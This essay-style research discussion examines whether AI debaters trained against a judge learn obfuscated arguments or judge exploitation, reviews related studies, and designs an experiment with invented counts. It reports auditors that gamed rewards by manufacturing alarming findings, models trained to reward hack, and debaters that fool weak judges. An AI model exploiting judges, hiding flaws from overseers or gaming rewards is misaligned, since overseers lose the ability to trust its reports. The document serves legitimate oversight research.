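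The first two rewards Rosu and Wang tried scored each investigation separately. One measured how concerning the findings were, and the other was pass or fail. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions they hadn't established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and used half of each training batch to teach the auditor not to raise false alarms about models with nothing to find.

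The best auditor trained this way ended up running controlled experiments, varying the scenario and comparing the replies instead of pressing for a confession. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

After two exploits failed, the auditor next learned to do good work. The result is a limited guide to debate, because Rosu and Wang knew what they had planted and could tell a real finding from an invented one. They also identified the auditors' strategies by grouping short summaries of 81,000 transcripts, and a summary wouldn't reveal a flaw that nobody could locate. Still, the auditor could have learned a third exploit, and as far as anyone can see, it did well without one.

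A debater that chooses its own answer can respond to a better judge by being right more often. Barnes and Christiano's debaters couldn't do this, because they had to defend the wrong answer. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to what a debater that chooses its own answer would learn, except on questions it can't answer correctly.

### What varied training would favour

Frontier models train on many kinds of task at once, and this could change which strategies persist. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning.

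An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, meaning that the AI reasons about what will earn reward and acts on it. In each environment, the AI can either use a skill specific to that task or reason about the reward. Each approach improves with use, and some of the improvement carries over to other environments. Reward-seeking tends to become the dominant approach as the number of environments grows, provided that it has an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do. It needs more environments if it is rarer at the start.

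An advantage for strategies that carry over seems to support "no", because the reusable tricks would benefit from it as long as the judge has the same weakness everywhere.

A supporter of "yes" can correctly reply that the recipe for obfuscation is general even though each argument isn't. But the toy model requires the skill to carry over between subjects, and finding a claim that Bob can't settle takes knowledge of the subject, so Alice may be good at it in physics but not in law. Varied training would favour obfuscation only if the skill were much the same in every subject and the judge no longer had a weakness that worked just as widely.

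More seriously, judge exploitation might teach the model to reason about what the judge will accept. The model could then plan obfuscated arguments rather than find them by chance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) gives some support for the idea that exploiting a grader teaches a model to reason about it. The paper tested how far a model's behaviour moves toward what it believes its grader will reward. The average shift was 33% for gpt-oss-120b and 86% for a version that researchers had trained to reward hack.

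They also found that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, and found no effect, so it is unclear how common the growth is. Vigji's finding doesn't bear directly on the reward-hacking result, which came from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to hack.

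Judge exploitation probably makes obfuscated arguments a little more likely to be learned, because it encourages models to reason about the judge. But a model that pursues the judge's approval isn't necessarily able to build an obfuscated argument, and it will presumably get approval in the easiest way available. In the short run, easy exploits outweigh the effect of reasoning about the judge, because they earn the reward that could otherwise reinforce obfuscation. The exploitation itself matters less than how designers respond to it and whether honest answers can still win afterward.

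### Why a safety case may have to assume the worst

Even good evidence that debaters rarely learn to obfuscate in training might not help a developer show that a system is safe. In the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the developer first argues that debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better by behaving differently. The developer then argues that debaters at such an equilibrium are honest most of the time.

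The first claim requires evidence that the models haven't left rewarding strategies untried. Buhl and colleagues call this an exploration guarantee, and say nobody yet knows how to get a robust one. They want one mainly because a model might deliberately avoid a strategy, such as making a good counterargument, so that training doesn't reinforce it.

Now suppose that obfuscated arguments exist and would win. The safety case then fails whether or not the debaters have discovered them. If they haven't, they are passing up reward, so training hasn't reached the equilibrium and the first claim is false. If they have, the equilibrium isn't honest and the second claim is false.

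This reasoning has a small gap, because an approximate equilibrium allows debaters to pass up small gains. If obfuscation worked on one question in 10,000, a debater that never used it would lose almost nothing on average. But those few questions could be important, and the developer wouldn't know which they were.

Longer training also gives a system more chances to find a strategy it missed before. Buhl and colleagues want training to continue while the system is in use, so that it stays honest when its tasks change. They note that its capabilities might improve during that time.

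Buhl and colleagues are equally cautious about the damage an error could do. Because the developer can't tell where the judge's rulings fail, they assume that each error does as much harm as it could, as though a very capable adversary had chosen the errors to work together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and 0.1% of them are bad. Ten ordinary mistakes would be unlikely to combine into serious harm, but under this assumption the developer has to show that sabotaging the research would take more than ten bad actions. An obfuscated argument that gets past the judge counts as one of the ten, whether the model planned it or found it by chance.

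Buhl and colleagues list whether obfuscated arguments actually emerge as an open empirical question, and none of this is a prediction that they will. Their plan avoids having to answer the question by using rules under which obfuscation is meant to lose. If the rules work, debaters gain nothing from obfuscated arguments, so it doesn't matter how good training is at finding them.

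## What experiment would separate the two?

In the comments on his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving called experiments on debate and similar methods "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem" of obfuscated arguments, and said that this leads to too little empirical work on the details. He wants more debates with human participants and more datasets that try to probe obfuscation.

Barnes agreed, and thought part of the trouble was that experimenters aim to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. That takes a lot of debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. She would prefer to use well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply, and to test whether debate gets the right answer with very high reliability, which is a much higher standard. Irving had recently made the same point to Pfau, because this standard set Barnes's physics debates apart from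 some of the later experiments.

The standard matters because it affects how many debates the experiment needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 75% accuracy, an experimenter needs about 1,250 debates in each group. But if debate is supposed to be right 99% of the time, two wrong verdicts in 20 careful debates would already be a bad sign, since a method that reliable would give at least two wrong verdicts in 20 less than 2% of the time.

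A significant gain in accuracy can also leave judges quite unreliable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, so they were still wrong about four times in ten. Each debater had at most 300 words in total, which leaves little room for an obfuscated argument.

Barnes's standard would show that debate fails, but finding out why requires further tests on the debates that went wrong. Nobody seems to have run an experiment like the one below, which uses the same Alice and Bob as before.

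### Choosing the questions

The argument has to be too long for Bob or the judge to check, yet the experimenter has to find its flaw. This is possible because the experimenter only needs to check a small sample of debates, and can do so after training. If Alice splits her claim in two and Bob picks a half in each of ten rounds, the full argument has 1,024 steps, but Alice writes out only the few that the debate reaches. Afterwards, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen which path Bob took can write out the rest. Checking every step for a sample of 200 debates takes about 205,000 checks, compared with about 100 million for a training run of 100,000 debates.

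Reviewing a large program would be a suitable task. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer may not know where they are. In the experiment, Alice says whether a program works correctly. The experimenter has put a bug in half of the programs, and both debaters can see whether the program crashed but not on which line, so they know whether there is a bug but not where it is.

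The judge can't see the crash report. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes hiding information as one of two ways to simulate a judge weaker than the debaters. The other is to use a less capable model, which may reason so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise. Hiding information seems better for this experiment, because the judge needs to be good at assessing single steps.

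One drawback is that a large program already has many places where a bug could go unnoticed, so Alice wouldn't need much skill to obfuscate. The experiment would be better if it also included questions where she has to build the argument herself. Research-level mathematics might work, since models already write long proofs with only a few bad steps. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) examined eight flawed proofs by one model and found that all eight failed because they introduced a premise without justifying it.

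Pfau proposed building a dataset of questions such as whether a textbook's proof, hidden from the judge, uses a particular theorem. The textbook supplies the correct answers, and the questions stand in for research advice that people might want from an AI, such as which experiment to run next. But a dishonest debater could describe a different, correct proof, so there might be no false mathematical step to show the judge. The dataset therefore seems better for measuring how often honest debaters can give a robust argument than for counting obfuscated arguments.

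### Training the debaters

The training could follow Kenton and colleagues, who trained both roles against a frozen judge, but remove the exploits they and others found. The judge sees only the disputed step and a comment from each debater. Comments have a word limit, so Alice can't win by overloading the judge with text, but her full argument can be any size. A program deletes any text that imitates the judge or the opponent. Bob picks which half to dispute, as in the older rules. The experiment doesn't use prover-estimator debate because that is meant to keep debaters from gaining by obfuscation.

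The debaters will probably find new exploits. When they do, the experimenter corrects the judge and resumes training. Before starting, the experimenter should write down how reliable the judge must become and how long training will continue after that. The experimenter should also keep copies of the debaters from before training.

### Three tests for each wrong verdict

After training, the experimenter takes a random sample of 200 debates that a false answer won, each about a different program, and locates the flaw in each argument. Every debate then goes through three tests:

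1. Show a fresh judge the flawed step and ask whether it is true.
2. Give Bob more time to search for the flaw.
3. Ask both debaters privately how likely the conclusion is to be wrong, and which step they suspect.

If the judge accepts the flawed step even when asked about it directly, Alice has exploited the judge. But the judge's answer may depend on how the experimenter words the question. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a model asked to check reasoning caught 31% of omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt based on a list of error types. With either prompt, it also raised false alarms on 20% of sound arguments. The experimenter should therefore fix the wording in advance and mix in true steps, so that a judge can't score well by rejecting everything.

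A judge that accepts a step in a longer argument may well reject that step when shown it alone. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports that models often write proofs containing faulty inferences that they reject in isolation.

In the second test, Bob earns a reward only for naming the right step, and the experimenter records how often he succeeds with different numbers of checks. If he is searching blindly for one false step among 1,024, he should find it about 5% of the time with 50 checks, 10% with 100 and 20% with 200. A much higher success rate would mean that the flaw was fairly easy to find and Bob had run out of time. If extra checks don't help, he is probably misreading the same step every time.

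The debaters' answers to the private questions show what they knew, so the experimenter can distinguish an obfuscated argument from an honest mistake or a flaw that Alice hid on purpose. The experimenter should ask the same questions about true conclusions for comparison.

### A worked example

Here is one way the 200 debates might turn out. The counts are invented, and Bob had 200 checks in the second test.

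| Does the judge reject the flawed step? | Can Bob find it? | What the debaters say privately | Debates | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Anything | 68 | Judge exploitation |
| No | No | Anything | 12 | Both failures |
| Yes | Yes | Anything | 52 | Bob had too little time |
| Yes | No | At least one thinks the conclusion is right | 18 | Honest mistake |
| Yes | No | Alice names the flawed step | 6 | Flaw hidden by Alice |
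| Yes | No | Both know the conclusion is wrong, and neither can name the step | 30 | Obfuscated argument |
| Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 14 | The experimenter couldn't find the flaw |

The share that qualifies as obfuscated is 30/200, or 15%. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 0.15 ± 0.05,

so the true share is probably between 10% and 20%. In this example, obfuscation is a real problem, but the judge accepts the flawed step in 80 debates, so fixing the judge should come first.

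The count of 30 is probably slightly low. With 200 checks, Bob would find about one in five obfuscated flaws by chance, and those debates would be counted in the row where he had too little time. The 30 debates that passed the test are therefore about four-fifths of the total, which was probably 37 or 38.

### Did training cause the obfuscation?

Some long arguments are hard to search for flaws even if no debater has learned to make them so. The experimenter should therefore run the same tests on debates from before training, and compare the share of all debates that contain obfuscation before and after training.

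Looking only at the wrong verdicts could be misleading. Suppose false answers win 2,000 of 10,000 debates before training, and 5% of those wins rely on obfuscated arguments. After training, false answers win only 600 of 10,000 debates, and 15% of those wins rely on obfuscated arguments. The obfuscated share has tripled because training removed most of the other mistakes, but the number of obfuscated wins has fallen slightly, from 100 to 90.

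A further control is to take long, correct arguments, introduce an error into one step of each, and ask Bob to find it. Barnes hopes for a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would easily locate a flaw in an argument if it had one, and this control measures that directly. If Bob finds 80% of the flaws in the altered arguments but only 20% in Alice's arguments of the same length, something about how she builds them makes their flaws harder to find. If he does equally badly on both, length is enough to explain his failures.

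### Varying the length

A second measurement changes the number of rounds while keeping the questions and Bob's budget the same. This table shows the chance that a false answer wins when Bob can check 50 steps and the judge rejects 95% of the false steps it sees.

| Rounds | Steps | If Bob always finds the flaw | If Bob has to search blindly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 5% | 5% |
| 8 | 256 | 5% | 81% |
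| 10 | 1,024 | 5% | 95% |

If only the judge's mistakes matter, the length of the argument doesn't affect how often false answers win. If Bob has to search the argument, false answers win far more often once it is larger than his search budget.

Alice might produce subtler steps when she has more rounds, which would make the judge less accurate on single steps. The simplest remedy is to compare only arguments whose false step the judge rejects when shown it. The experimenter should also measure the effect of length before training.

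### Flaws that the experimenter can't find

The 14 unresolved debates in the example are a serious problem, because the best-hidden flaws are the ones the experimenter is most likely to miss. If all 14 were obfuscated, the obfuscated share would be 22% instead of 15%. Allowing for sampling error as well, it could be from about 10% to 28%.

Most studies of oversight avoid this difficulty because they don't look for the flaw. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that researchers usually check whether judges reach the right verdict, and pay far less attention to whether judges have identified the real problem. They collected long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, and had experts mark the errors. An experimenter could use solutions like these to measure how many flaws the planned search misses.

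Formal proof checkers can help with mathematics, but they can also introduce mistakes by confirming a formal statement that doesn't quite mean what the original sentence meant. When Wang and colleagues relaxed their test for such mismatches, their method gave exactly the right answer on 71% of olympiad proofs, down from 81%.

### Judges who already know the answer

Judges who already know the answer would make obfuscation look less effective than it is. GPT-5.2, a judge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, was right about 85% of the time before it read a debate.

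A similar problem may explain an encouraging result from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model answered hard questions better than either could alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found that people who answered factual questions correctly had asked the model less, and that accuracy was highest when they hadn't asked it anything. This suggests many people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. That strategy works when the model is usually right, but it doesn't require anyone to find a flaw.

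In their main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. Both groups scored about the same as the model, which was right 75% of the time. After their research, people were on average more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods, not a debate with several turns, so their results aren't evidence that debate fails.

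It does show how a judge's trust in Alice could distort the first test. A judge who expects her to be right might accept a false step that it would otherwise reject, and the experimenter would count this as a weakness in the judge's understanding. To avoid this, the experimenter shouldn't tell the judge in that test who made the claim or what conclusion it supports. The experimenter should also record each judge's answer before the debate and leave out questions that judges can reliably answer by themselves.

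### Easy tasks and small samples

If the task is too easy, either failure will rarely show up. When false answers win only 2% of debates, the experimenter needs 10,000 debates to collect 200 wrong verdicts. A pilot run should confirm that Bob can tell right answers from wrong ones much better than the judge can. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic had this advantage.

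A small sample can easily miss rare obfuscation. If 2% of the wrong verdicts involve it, a sample of 20 will contain no examples about two thirds of the time, while a sample of 200 will contain none only about 2% of the time. Even if a sample of 200 contains none, the true share could still be as high as 1.5%.

That many debates would be very expensive with the well-trained human judges Barnes has in mind. One compromise is to have models judge the 200 and people judge perhaps 20 more, with as much time as they need. The smaller set couldn't give a useful estimate of how common obfuscation is, but it would test whether people fail on the same arguments as the model judge.
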